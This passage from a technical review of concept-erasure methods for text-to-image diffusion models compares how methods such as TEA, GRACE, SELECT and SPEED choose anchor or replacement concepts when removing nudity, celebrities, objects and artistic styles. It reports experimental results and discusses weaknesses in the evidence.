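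Even when a method names no replacement, someone still has to decide what counts as part of the concept. Xue and colleagues tested ESD on objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Accuracy on the erased names fell from 83.33% to 3.33%, but accuracy on synonyms and subtypes, such as "Siamese cat" for "cat", fell only from 91.60% to 39.92%. Accuracy on related objects that should have been unaffected fell from 80.63% to 69.89%.

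Their own method keeps ESD's training signal and has a language model write two lists for each concept, one of other expressions to erase and one of related concepts to retain. With these lists, accuracy on the synonyms and subtypes fell to 26.31%, while accuracy on the related objects stayed at 79.56%. They used a language model because distances between CLIP embeddings were unreliable, placing "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539).

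### Taking the destination from the rest of the prompt

The prompt "a topless woman in a garden" describes a woman and a garden as well as nudity. A blank anchor contains no information about the woman or the garden. Two methods from 2026 are designed to preserve both.

TEA retrains the text encoder using 50 prompts containing nudity, each with five safe counterparts, all written by a language model. For example, "topless woman in garden" is paired with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small second network, the discriminator, is trained to classify each token's embedding by which kind of prompt it came from. At the same time, the encoder is trained to make the discriminator classify the prompts containing nudity as safe, while a penalty keeps the embeddings of the safe prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

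Nothing in this procedure measures the distance between "topless woman" and any particular dress, which is why the paper does not count the anchor prompts as replacements. To check this, the TEA team built a second set of anchors by deleting the concept and inserting nothing, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". They added light paraphrases but no mention of clothing, and changed no other setting. They then ran three collections of adversarial prompts, which are written to bring the nudity back, and counted how often they succeeded:

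| Adversarial prompts | Original model | Anchors with clothing | Anchors by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 93.20% | 1.20% | 4.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 0.00% | 0.93% |
| P4D | 86.40% | 2.21% | 2.57% |

The CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.65 with either set. The team attributes the small rise in successful attacks to ambiguous leftovers such as "a woman taking a bath", which can still suggest nudity. This agrees with their proof that the rate at which concept prompts still yield the concept can't exceed the rate for anchor prompts plus a term for how well a classifier can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Anchors that hint at nudity raise the rate for anchor prompts, and so raise the bound.

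The test shows that TEA does not need the clothing words. It is weaker evidence that TEA has no destination, because Stable Diffusion will usually draw "a woman standing at the beach" with clothes on, so both sets of anchors lead to much the same pictures. In the paper's theory, training ideally ends when the embeddings of concept prompts and anchor prompts have identical distributions. A nude prompt would then produce what some anchor prompt produces, which also suggests that TEA has a destination. That destination is a set of prompts, whereas other methods use a single prompt. A better test would use anchors that are equally safe but concern something else, such as landscapes.

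Because the encoder mixes information between tokens, TEA has to work on more than the word that names the concept. Applying the discriminator only to the tokens that express nudity raised the success rate of the MMA prompts from 1.20% to 28.30%.

GRACE does without written anchors altogether and computes one for each training prompt. Let $p$ be the CLIP embedding of the whole prompt and $e$ that of the erased concept, both scaled to length one. The anchor is what remains of the prompt after subtracting the part that points along the concept, scaled back to length one:

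$$a=\frac{p-(p^{T}e)\,e}{\|p-(p^{T}e)\,e\|} .$$

If $e=(1,0)$ and $p=(0.8,0.6)$, the remainder is $(0,0.6)$ and the anchor $a$ is $(0,1)$. In training, the model estimates the finished picture from a noisy latent, and CLIP turns that estimate into an embedding. The loss falls as this embedding gets closer to $a$. So when a user asks for "Snoopy on a beach", the remaining words, "on a beach", should determine what appears.

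This works best when the prompt contains plenty besides the name. If the prompt is so short that $p^{T}e=0.95$, the remainder has a length of only 0.31, and scaling it back up magnifies it more than three times. The guidance then consists entirely of the slight differences between "a photo of Snoopy" and "Snoopy". The subtraction may also remove too much, since Snoopy's embedding presumably overlaps with that of dogs in general. In "Snoopy chasing a dog", removing Snoopy's direction would also remove some of the dog.

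Gong and colleagues did check how erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.5 affected images of dogs. On FID, where lower is better, GRACE scored 24.50, ESD 35.20 and MACE 75.40. For images of Snoopy, GRACE lowered the CLIP score from 28.32 to 20.07, while ESD lowered it to 25.44. SPM, another method that adds small modules to the model, lowered it more than either, to 19.38.

It is hard to know how much of this is due to the anchor. GRACE also penalises changes outside the directions in which the model's internal features vary most for the erased concept, and at generation time a gate keeps its added modules nearly inactive unless those directions are activated. In an experiment on nudity, removing the gate raised FID on preserved content from 19.27 to 27.50, and removing the penalty raised it to 28.30. All the variants used the same kind of anchor. Images of an ordinary dog may be preserved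 mainly because the gate stays nearly shut.

### Leaving the choice to a rule

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, present a method that chooses a replacement for every erased concept without needing a person to do it. They describe the method as free of "pre-defined anchor concepts", but by "anchor" they mean what the method preserves, not the replacement.

Seo and colleagues choose the retained set without listing the erased concept's neighbours. They insert each erased name into 2,582 sentence templates to capture how its embedding varies with context, then fit a probability distribution to the resulting embeddings. They erase the embeddings from the dense middle of the distribution and keep those at its edges, which mark where the concept stops, fixed.

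The method chooses the replacement from a pool of candidates. It ranks them by similarity to the erased concept and takes the first whose cosine similarity is no higher than 0.3, which rules out near-duplicates. It then adds the two candidates most similar to that one. If the three together vary too much, which could lead to poor images, it moves down the ranking and tries again. It then computes a linear map, plus a constant shift, that brings the erased concept's distribution as close as possible to the merged distribution of the three.

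In one example, "Chris Evans" is redirected to a blend of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. An unrestricted map produced faces resembling the individual actors, while the linear map produced a new face somewhere between them. Blending tends to shorten the embeddings, which weakens their effect on the image, so the method rescales them to their original length.

Seo and colleagues compared several replacements while erasing 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are the percentages of images in which a face recogniser identified the celebrity named in the prompt:

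| Replacement | Erased celebrities | 100 retained celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.35% | 90.86% |
| A generic phrase, such as "a person" | 0.17% | 86.48% |
| One similar concept | 0.24% | 89.64% |
| Blend of three | 0.24% | 89.37% |
| Blend of five | 2.08% | 88.96% |
| Blend of ten | 3.92% | 88.72% |

A specific replacement preserved other celebrities about three points better than the generic phrase and suppressed the erased one almost equally well. A single replacement did as well as the blend of three, or slightly better. The team still chose three so that the erased name would produce an anonymous face rather than another identifiable person. The blend answers the fairness argument against replacements but lowers preservation by about a quarter of a point.

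The labour argument also looks weaker after Seo and colleagues' largest experiment, which erased 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters at once. They collected 8,120 responses from 203 people, who compared images from the original and edited models. Participants judged that the concept was still there in 9.9% of images for erased celebrities and 68.8% for retained ones. For UCE, the figures were 20.0% and 27.8%. A rule can evidently choose replacements for about 2,000 concepts, but it needs candidates to choose from. Seo and colleagues supplied separate pools of celebrities, styles and characters, so someone still had to sort the erased concepts into those categories.

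## Redirecting to a broader category

Kumari and colleagues want the edited model to return an ordinary painting of olive trees when a user asks for one in the style of Van Gogh. The user chooses the anchor, which should contain the erased concept or resemble it. In their main experiments on characters and styles, Kumari and colleagues always use an anchor that contains the erased concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh and "fish" for Nemo.

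*Erasing with Precision* (2025) defends the same choice because the erased concept shares features with its broader category. R2D2 is a robot, so a picture of another robot still matches part of a prompt for R2D2. Likewise, the ideal result for "a photo of Elon Musk" is a photo of some other human. A broad category such as "person" also avoids the unfairness of redirecting to a named individual.

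### Matching two distributions

Kumari and colleagues' method trains the edited model so that its pictures for the erased concept $e$ follow the same distribution as the original model's pictures for the anchor $a$. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows when one often produces pictures that the other makes unlikely:

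$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z_0,\dots,z_T\mid a)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta'}(z_0,\dots,z_T\mid e)\big).$$

Here $z_T$ is the pure noise at the start of generation, $z_0$ is the finished picture, and the other latents are the stages in between.

Nobody can compute this directly for whole pictures, but it breaks down into steps. The model produces each latent from the one before, so the probability of a whole sequence is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise has the same distribution in both models and cancels. Each remaining step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and the divergence between two such distributions is proportional to the squared distance between their means. The mean depends only on the current latent, which both models share, and on the predicted noise. What remains is the difference between the two predictions:

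$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{z_t\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid a)}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,e)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $w_t$ is a weight for each step. Other fine-tuning methods use the same squared distance. The derivation also specifies which pictures to measure it on, namely noisy pictures of the anchor. Kumari and colleagues tried measuring it on pictures of the erased concept instead, which worked slightly better for styles and worse for characters.

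To build the training set for Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat" and used the original model to generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. For a style, they collected 200 captions close to the word "painting" and added phrases such as "in the style of Van Gogh". The two prompts in a pair differ only in the name, so training doesn't push the model to change the olive trees.

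The team tested two losses. The "model-based" loss is the one derived above, with two shortcuts to save time and memory. Training adds noise to the ready-made pictures instead of running the generator each time, and the network being edited supplies the anchor prediction itself, so no frozen copy is needed. The "noise-based" loss pairs "a photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat and trains the model in the ordinary way to predict the noise added to that picture. Both losses push the model towards the same result, but the noise in any one picture varies randomly around the average that a good model predicts. This may be why the noise-based version learned more slowly, taking 200 training steps compared with 100 for the model-based version. It also did worse on Nemo and R2D2.

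When a superclass anchor's name is part of the erased concept's name, training on the erased concept also changes how the model responds to the anchor, as with "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". The model-based shortcut makes this worse because the edited network supplies its own reference, so the loss stays low if "cat" and "Grumpy Cat" drift together. Kumari and colleagues therefore add the standard diffusion training loss on the cat pictures with their original prompts, which keeps "cat" producing cats. For Grumpy Cat, they give this loss the same weight as the main loss.

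### Results and the test of the anchor

Kumari and colleagues erased four characters, four painters' styles and eight memorised training images, which the model reproduces almost exactly. After they erased Grumpy Cat, images generated from prompts for it had an average CLIP score of 0.639 against its name. Images of four cat breeds, including the Persian and the British Shorthair, scored 0.796 against their own names. The edited models had an average FID of 16.99 on everyday captions, compared with 16.35 for the original model.

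They also tried erasing a concept without redirecting it, by training the model to do badly on pictures of that concept. The longer they trained, the noisier the images became. This baseline also damaged related concepts more than redirecting did. For example, erasing R2D2 changed BB-8, another *Star Wars* robot. The comparison supports redirecting the concept to something, but the baseline is much cruder than ESD.

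In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) repeated the Van Gogh and Grumpy Cat experiments with the same anchors. They found the same trends, including that the noise-based loss performed worse, but caution that they did not reproduce the exact scores.

Kumari and colleagues' test of the anchor is much smaller than the rest of their study. They erased Grumpy Cat twice more, once with "British Shorthair Cat" as the anchor and once with "Felidae", the biological family that includes lions and tigers as well as house cats. They show sample images for each and conclude that "both anchor concepts work well", but give no scores.

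The samples suggest that suppressing Grumpy Cat doesn't require one exact category. They can't show whether the three anchors damaged other breeds equally. The test also doesn't cover distant anchors, since all three are within the cat family. Bui and colleagues later compared anchors, including "Dog" for "English Springer", and found that closely related ones preserved other concepts best.

### The default in 2026

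Three years later, researchers still choose a broader category first. Chatthee and colleagues use "person" for every celebrity and "a painting in the style of an artist" for every painter. For characters and products, they use "cartoon" for Mickey Mouse, "laptop" for MacBook, "robot" for R2D2 and "cat" for Grumpy Cat. They redirect nudity to "dressed person". They also used their method to erase Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX, and detectors recognised the erased concept in 1% of the images.

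*Differential Vector Erasure* uses the anchor in a different way. A flow-matching model such as FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy latent, where a diffusion model predicts noise. At each step, the method computes the velocity for the anchor and subtracts the velocity for the erased concept. The result, $\Delta v$, points away from the erased concept and towards the anchor. The method then measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt, $v$, points along it:

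$$s=\frac{v\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}.$$

If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the prompt is heading towards the erased concept, and the method adds a correction of size $\gamma(\tau-s)$ along $\Delta v$. The experiments use $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$. A prompt with $s=-25$ therefore receives a correction of 30 and ends at $+5$, on the anchor's side. A prompt with $s=-10$ is above the threshold and receives no correction. The anchor supplies a direction, and the picture doesn't have to match what the anchor prompt would have produced.

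The team first chose anchors by hand, preferring a superclass. They then gave the task to a language model, gpt-5.3-chat, with these rules:

- Use the immediate parent category if there is a clear and specific one, and avoid categories as abstract as "object" or "thing".
- If there is no such category, use a concept that is easy to distinguish from the erased one.
- Use a single noun or a phrase of one or two words.
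- Choose something the image model can draw clearly.
- Don't include or imply the erased concept.

The instructions also give "Eiffel Tower" to "tower" as an example of a good choice. They list "dog" to "pet" as a bad choice because a picture of a pet is very likely to show a dog, and "house" to "building" as another because the two are too similar. For "dog", they recommend the sibling "cat" as the anchor, even though "animal" is an obvious parent.

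The team tested both sets of anchors on 12 object classes, with 20 images for each. Without erasure, a classifier recognised the prompted object in 88.3% of images. This fell to 3.3% with the human choices and 6.7% with the language model's, while accuracy on the other classes was 86.3% and 85.9%. For five classes, including banana ("fruit") and goose ("bird"), the human and the language model chose the same anchor. They disagreed on the other seven:

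| Erased concept | Human choice | Still recognised | Language model's choice | Still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | instrument | 5% | brass instrument | 25% |
| Chain saw | tool | 5% | power tool | 15% |
| Cassette player | electronic device | 0% | audio player | 5% |
| Church | building | 0% | temple | 10% |
| Parachute | cloth | 0% | umbrella | 5% |
| English springer | dog | 0% | cat | 0% |
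| Gas pump | pump | 10% | vending machine | 0% |

### How broad the category should be

A French horn is a brass instrument, a musical instrument and an object, so the instruction to use a broader category doesn't determine which one to pick. In the first three rows of the table, both choices are broader than the erased concept, but the language model's choice is the narrower of the two. In all three, the narrower category left more of the erased concept, which was recognisable in 9 of 60 images overall, compared with 2 of 60 for the wider category.

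This may be because French horns make up a larger share of brass instruments than of instruments in general. As with nudity and the empty prompt, the erased concept can still appear as often as it does in pictures generated from the anchor.

Redirecting to the wider category didn't clearly harm other classes more than redirecting to the narrower one in this test. For chain saw, French horn and cassette player, average accuracy on the other 11 classes was 82%, 86% and 90% with the wider categories, and 83%, 87% and 89% with the narrower ones. But those classes include no other musical instruments or tools, so the test couldn't detect damage to trumpets or drills, where the linear picture predicts the most harm.

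An anchor can also be too broad. In Seo and colleagues' test, redirecting to "a person" preserved other celebrities less well than redirecting to a similar celebrity. Measurements by Chatthee and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that "person" describes every celebrity correctly but is not especially close to them in the model's representation. The researchers compared concepts with their anchors inside the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For 50 celebrities, the average similarity to the generic anchor was 0.48, not much higher than the 0.37 for randomly chosen object names. For 50 artistic styles, the gap was wider, with 0.65 for the generic anchor and 0.34 for the random names.

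The distance to the category also varies a great deal, with similarities for the celebrities ranging from 0.13 to 0.88. Chatthee and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the erased concept to reach its category. If $W$ is a key or value matrix before the edit and $W'$ the same matrix afterwards, training penalises any violation of two conditions:

$$\text{sim}(W'e,We)\le m_{\text{push}},\qquad \frac{\text{sim}(W'e,Wa)}{\text{sim}(We,Wa)}\ge m_{\text{pull}}.$$

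The push condition moves the erased concept away from its old position, and the pull condition makes it keep at least a set proportion, $m_{\text{pull}}$, of its original similarity to the anchor. In the paper's example, the anchor is "professional", and the original similarities are 0.9 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "street performer". A fixed minimum of 0.6 would let "nurse" lose a third of its similarity but force "street performer" closer to "professional" than it started. With $m_{\text{pull}}=0.8$, the minimum is 0.72 for "nurse" and 0.32 for "street performer".

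The proportional minimum balanced erasure and preservation better than a fixed one. The team tried six values of $m_{\text{pull}}$ from 0 to 1 on a separate set of celebrities and chose 0.40, which means an erased celebrity needs to keep only 40% of its similarity to "person". A proportional minimum makes the method less sensitive to how far away the category is, but someone still has to choose between "person" and "U.S. president".

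The breadth of the erased concept also matters, because *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that prompts naming subclasses can bring back an erased superclass.

### Concepts without a clear category

Nudity best illustrates the difficulty. The natural broader category is "person", but that includes nude people. The anchors used instead, "dressed person" and "dressed", are closer to opposites of nudity than to categories containing it. They still appear to work. With "dressed" as the anchor, *Differential Vector Erasure* cut exposed body parts detected in FLUX's images from 605 to 146 over 4,703 risky prompts, while FID rose only from 21.32 to 21.70.

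Defenders of the superclass can reply that it is meant to keep the harmless part of the request, and that a contrasting concept sometimes does this better. The fallback rule follows this reasoning, and its results are respectable. In the last four rows of the table, where the language model chose something other than a broader category, the classifier recognised the erased object in 3 of 80 images, compared with 2 of 80 for the human choices. However, the language model didn't use the fallback only in hard cases. It chose "cat" for "English springer", which has a clear parent in "dog", perhaps because its instructions recommend "cat" as the anchor for "dog".

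When the erased concept combines two things, dropping one gives a broader category. Kumari and colleagues erased "kids with guns" using "kids" as the anchor, with extra losses to preserve "kids" and "guns" separately. For the prompt "kids with guns", the pictures' CLIP similarity to "kids" barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, while their similarity to "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

A painter's style can be redirected to any of several broader categories. *Erasing with Precision* gives "impressionism" as a replacement for Monet's style, whereas Kumari and colleagues use painting in general. Redirecting to impressionism keeps more of what the user asked for, but also more of what Monet shares with other impressionists.

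With a fixed template such as "a painting", there is no need to classify each artist, but evidence for this approach on newer models is limited. *Differential Vector Erasure* redirected Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso to this template on FLUX. A style classifier never ranked the right artist first, even for the unedited model, so there was little imitation to remove. The share of images with Picasso among the classifier's top five guesses fell from 42% to 28%.

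### When the category looks like the erased concept

Redirecting "dog" to the broader category "pet" achieves little if the model usually draws a dog when asked for a pet. "Laptop" could be a weak anchor for "MacBook" for the same reason, if the model's typical laptop looks like a MacBook. *TEA* found that nudity can also survive when the explicit word is gone, with anchors such as "a woman taking a bath".

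Memorised images are an extreme case. Kumari and colleagues wanted to stop particular captions from reproducing particular training pictures, and used paraphrases of each caption as anchors, but many of the paraphrases reproduced the same picture. They then generated more paraphrases, added the three that most often produced the memorised picture to the prompts being erased, and kept the ten that least often did as anchors. They also used an image-similarity measure to remove any remaining copies from the 1,000 pictures used to train the erasure. Across the eight cases, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

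The same screening would work for an ordinary category. A developer who wants to redirect "dog" to "pet" could generate 1,000 pets and discard the dogs, leaving a training set of cats, rabbits and hamsters. The noise-based loss would then train the model to draw those animals. Screening would help less with the model-based loss, because its anchor prediction still comes from the word "pet", whichever pictures the developer keeps.

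Newer methods also offer some protection against an anchor that is too close to the erased concept. The push condition in Chatthee and colleagues' method requires the erased concept to leave its old position even if the anchor is nearby. *Differential Vector Erasure* corrects by more than is needed to reach the threshold. Neither helps much if the model barely distinguishes the anchor from the erased concept, because $\Delta v$ is then small and its direction may be unreliable. How close two words seem can also be misleading. The instructions reject "building" as an anchor for "house", but when the same team chose "building" by hand as the anchor for "church", it removed "church" from all 20 images.

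### Damage to the category itself

If the model gets worse at generating the anchor, prompts for the erased concept will also produce worse images. Garg and Tiwari saw signs of this when they erased the Starbucks logo using "logo" as the anchor. The CLIP score fell for both the trademark and the anchor, and they suspect the model was losing its ability to generate logos in general. They had also switched to retraining the whole image network, which may have spread the damage further.

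*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing a "person" as more celebrities are erased. After MACE or either of two other methods had erased 30 concepts within "person" or "bird", the model could no longer produce coherent images of that category.

The method protects the category instead of using it as an anchor. A language model sorts the erased concepts into groups and names the category each group shares. For each group, the method trains a small add-on that reduces the image's attention to the erased names. The add-on changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+AB$, where $B$ picks out a few directions in the text embedding and $A$ maps them to a change in the output. The method fixes $B$ so that it ignores the main directions used by descriptions of the category. For an embedding $h$ made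 up only of those directions, $Bh=0$, so the output stays at $Wh$ for any $A$.

Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornographic concepts at once. Pictures of the broader categories had a CLIP score of 26.09 with their method, 25.51 with MACE and 24.81 with UCE. Tu and colleagues concede that suppression may be weaker when the erased concepts have little in common.

Their comparison of versions suggests that knowing the category matters less than the design implies. With an ordinary add-on that trains both $A$ and $B$, the score for the broader categories was 25.19. Fixing $B$ at random values raised it to 26.08, and choosing $B$ to avoid the category raised it only slightly more, to 26.21. Each add-on uses five directions out of hundreds, so even a random choice will mostly avoid any particular category. Choosing $B$ to avoid the category made more difference for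 retained celebrities, raising accuracy from 81.12% with a random $B$ to 83.38%.

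## Redirecting to a sibling concept

If a developer erases "dog" by redirecting it to a broader category such as "pet", the model can still draw dogs. Redirecting it to the sibling "cat" avoids this, because no cat is a dog, and still keeps the picture about household animals.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for sibling anchors in *Beyond Fixed Anchors*. After comparing six kinds of anchor, they settled on what they call a "sibling exclusive concept", which has the same parent category as the erased concept but different core features. They argue that the shared parent keeps the change to the model small, which protects related concepts. They also argue that the different features give the redirected name a clear endpoint and make the erased concept less likely to return. The two requirements are in tension because a concept's closest siblings also tend to share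 most of its features.

### How SELECT picks a sibling

SELECT, the team's procedure, automates the choice in about four seconds per concept. It produces an anchor and a list of retained concepts, which a separate method, such as MACE or SPEED (the closed-form editor by Li and colleagues), then uses to edit the model.

A language model first proposes candidates. It is instructed to choose concepts in the same broad category and at the same level as the erased concept, excluding synonyms and subtypes. For "corgi", the paper lists dachshund, poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua, shih tzu, pug and French bulldog.

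The next step scores how strongly each candidate evokes the things people associate with the erased concept. SELECT collects eight associated words by completing sentences such as "When people think of corgi, they think of ...". It then uses BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, to compute

$$U(a)=\frac{P(w\mid a)}{P(w\mid e)},$$

where $P(w\mid a)$ is the probability that BERT fills the blank in a sentence about the candidate $a$ with the associated word $w$, and $P(w\mid e)$ is the same probability for the erased concept. A low ratio is better. As replacements for "car", train scored 0.27, bus 0.34, bicycle 0.56, motorcycle 0.89 and truck 1.34, so a truck evoked the associations of a car more strongly than a car did.

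The reasoning is that a prompt about roads and traffic may bring cars back even after an edit to the word "car", especially if the anchor belongs in the same scenes. However, the associated words listed for "car" are "appearance", "size", "design", "weight", "construction" and "power", which would apply to almost any manufactured object. Those for "blood" include "taste" and "food", and four of the five candidates to replace blood scored above 1. The evidence for the score is mainly sample images for these two concepts, in which less of the erased concept returned when the anchor had a lower score.

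The score may also matter little for a concept as specific as a corgi. The probability BERT gave "knife" was 64 times as high in sentences containing its associations as in neutral ones. For "corgi", it was only about a sixth as high.

The candidates with low ratios go on to a test of how naturally they fit the original prompts. Perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds a piece of text, with lower values for more natural sentences. SELECT compares the original prompt $p$ with $p_a$, the same prompt with the candidate's name substituted:

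$$\text{coherence}(a)=\frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p_a)} .$$

In an invented example, "a corgi asleep on the sofa" has a perplexity of 60. Replacing "corgi" with "dachshund" raises the perplexity to 75, which gives a coherence of 60/75 = 0.8. Replacing it with "giraffe" raises it to 150, which gives 0.4. The candidate with the highest coherence becomes the redirect target.

Dachshund scored well above most of the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues link this to its corgi-like outline and proportions, although perplexity depends only on text. The resemblance also makes dachshund an awkward example of a sibling with different core features. The October 2026 version of the paper lists it as a visually similar anchor for corgi, rather than a sibling exclusive one, in its comparison of anchor types.

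Finally, the candidates not chosen as the target become retained concepts. When the editor redirects "corgi" to "dachshund", it is also set to leave poodles, beagles and the other candidates unchanged, since the edit is most likely to damage concepts close to the erased one.

In an earlier version of the paper, this left corgis recognisable in 0.1% of images, compared with 31.7% when they were redirected to the empty prompt. Accuracy on other dog breeds was 77.3%, almost the same as the original model's 77.0%.

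### Results on objects

For the October 2026 version, the team used SPEED to erase nine object concepts, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier still recognised the erased concept in an average of 45.9% of images with the empty prompt as the anchor, 35.6% with a fixed "general" anchor and 0.5% with SELECT. The earlier version tested ten concepts and gives a fuller breakdown:

| Anchor | Erased concept | Synonyms | Neighbours | Unrelated objects |
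|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 97.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Empty prompt | 32.5% | 50.4% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| General anchor | 27.1% | 49.8% | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| SELECT | 3.6% | 25.6% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

SELECT removed far more of each concept and, on average, did not damage neighbouring concepts. But about a quarter of the images prompted with synonyms still showed the erased concept.

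Much of the difference in preservation comes from "dog". When the team erased it, accuracy on its neighbours was 44.4% with the general anchor, 72.7% with the empty prompt and 99.4% with SELECT. Without "dog", the average accuracy on neighbours would be 93.3%, 94.0% and 95.1%, respectively. The gap in suppression is more consistent across concepts.

SELECT did worst on "bird". The classifier still recognised birds in 21.7% of images, and accuracy on neighbours fell to 82.9%, compared with 97.4% for the empty prompt. The siblings listed for "bird" are penguin, pelican and flamingo, which are all birds. The instructions to the language model forbid subtypes and give eagles and seagulls as examples to avoid, but no later step checks that the output follows this rule.

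### What the comparison can and cannot separate

The general anchor for objects was "ground", which is unrelated to them, so these results are weak evidence on whether a sibling works better than a broader category. Li and colleagues illustrate SPEED by redirecting Snoopy to "dog", and a fair test of siblings would include broader categories like this as anchors.

The SELECT runs also differed from the fixed-anchor runs in their retained concepts, not only in their anchors. In a closed-form edit, the anchor determines the shift, and the retained concepts determine how far it spreads. The better results for neighbours could therefore come largely from retaining the runners-up. Sample images for "banana" support this explanation. With SELECT's anchor but without the runners-up, the model drew apples, coconuts, mangoes and pineapples poorly, and adding the runners-up improved those images.

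Of those test fruits, apple and pineapple were also among the siblings SELECT proposed for "banana", so the method was probably instructed to protect them. Coconut and mango, which weren't on that list, are better evidence that the protection extends to other fruits.

The anchor probably explains most of the stronger suppression, though only in comparison with "ground" and the empty prompt. The retained set is a less likely explanation because requiring an editor to preserve more concepts usually leaves it less freedom to change the erased one.

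The settings in the October 2026 version also switch off the filter SPEED normally uses to choose which concepts to protect. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the filter reduced the average FID for four other artists from 48.17 to 38.02, meaning that images in those artists' styles changed less.

### Celebrities

For celebrities, the general anchor was "a person", so this comparison does compare siblings with a broader category. Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and tested retention on 100 others. With SPEED, SELECT cut the share of images in which a face recogniser identified the erased person from 24.2% to 12.7%. Accuracy on the other celebrities fell from 89.3% to 88.7%. The harmonic mean of suppression and retention rose from 81.99 to 87.99.

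With MACE, the generic phrase did slightly better than SELECT's anchors, which lowered the harmonic mean from 87.30 to 86.33. Results in the earlier version, where the mean fell to 86.15, show that worse retention caused the drop. The recogniser identified about 2.5% of erased celebrities with either kind of anchor, but its accuracy on retained celebrities fell from 79.02% to 77.19%. MACE already suppressed the names so thoroughly that a more specific anchor added little.

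The set-up of the editor can matter as much as the anchor. Li and colleagues had already erased 100 celebrities with SPEED and reported a harmonic mean of 89.63, higher than SELECT achieved with the same editor. The recogniser identified 5.87% of their erased celebrities and 85.54% of the retained ones. The two teams used different prompts and sampling settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but SELECT's six-point gain was over a weaker baseline than Li and colleagues had reported.

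### Artistic styles

Sibling concepts are harder to define for a painter's style. Zhang and colleagues ask the language model for styles at a similar level of detail but with different brushwork, colour, composition or texture. Their examples for Van Gogh are photorealism and De Stijl, a movement known for straight lines and primary colours. Both count as siblings only because they are also styles of art.

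The earlier version reports CLIP scores for 100 erased artists and 100 retained ones. The gap between the two is Lu and colleagues' $H_a$, where higher is better:

| Editor and anchor | Erased artists | Retained artists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, "art" | 26.93 | 28.63 | 1.70 |
| SPEED, empty prompt | 23.91 | 26.51 | 2.60 |
| SPEED, SELECT | 25.70 | 27.80 | 2.10 |
| MACE, "art" | 22.47 | 28.20 | 5.73 |
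| MACE, empty prompt | 22.93 | 28.29 | 5.36 |
| MACE, SELECT | 22.03 | 28.05 | 6.02 |

SELECT suppressed styles more than "art" did with both editors, but it also lowered the score on retained artists. With SPEED, that score fell from the original model's 29.03 to 27.80, about three times the loss with "art". The empty prompt had the widest gap under SPEED, but the team says the images it produced were severely distorted, which would lower the scores without producing a usable painting.

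It is also doubtful that SELECT's scores chose most of these anchors. In the earlier version, the artists are listed alphabetically, from Brent Heighton to Clemens Ascher, and so are the anchors, from abstract expressionism to vorticism. The two lists could have been sorted separately, but the October 2026 version replaces some of the anchors, and several replacements suit the artist in the same position, which suggests that the lists are paired. For example, "streamlined art-deco robot illustration style" is in the same position as Brian Despain, who is known for painting robots. If the lists are paired, most artists were assigned a movement by alphabetical position, and Claude Monet was redirected to vaporwave. The results would then be better evidence about assigning artists a variety of other styles than about finding the best sibling for each.

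### When siblings are also on the list

SELECT sends "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "cat". The object experiments erased one concept at a time, so the two never met. If a developer erased both together with SPEED's objective, the ideal solution would satisfy

$$(W+\Delta)e_{\text{cat}}=We_{\text{dog}},\qquad (W+\Delta)e_{\text{dog}}=We_{\text{cat}} .$$

Both equations can hold at once because the anchors are the original model's responses. The edited model would draw dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog". If a classifier checked each image for the animal named in its prompt, suppression would appear perfect, although the model could still draw both animals.

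The swap leaves the response to $e_{\text{cat}}+e_{\text{dog}}$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the response to $e_{\text{cat}}-e_{\text{dog}}$, as adding and subtracting the two equations shows. The response to a word halfway between the two, perhaps "pet", would hardly change. But the response to a word on the cat side, such as "kitten", would tend to shift to the dog side, so the swap could affect words that nobody had listed.

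Erasing "cat" and "dog" one after the other, with each redirected to the other, can fail in a different way. After the first edit, "cat" produces dogs. If the second edit takes its anchor from the edited model, it redirects "dog" to that model's response for "cat", which is already a dog, so the edit changes nothing.

A longer chain has a similar problem. If Snoopy is redirected to Mickey Mouse and Mickey Mouse to Donald Duck, prompts for Snoopy produce Mickey Mouse, whom the developer also meant to remove. The runners-up can also conflict with the erasures. Mickey Mouse is among the siblings listed for Snoopy, so if another character became the anchor, SELECT would add Mickey Mouse to the retained concepts. A developer erasing both Snoopy and Mickey Mouse would then be asking the editor to change Mickey Mouse and keep him the same. SPEED can keep retained concepts exactly unchanged, in which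 case it couldn't erase him.

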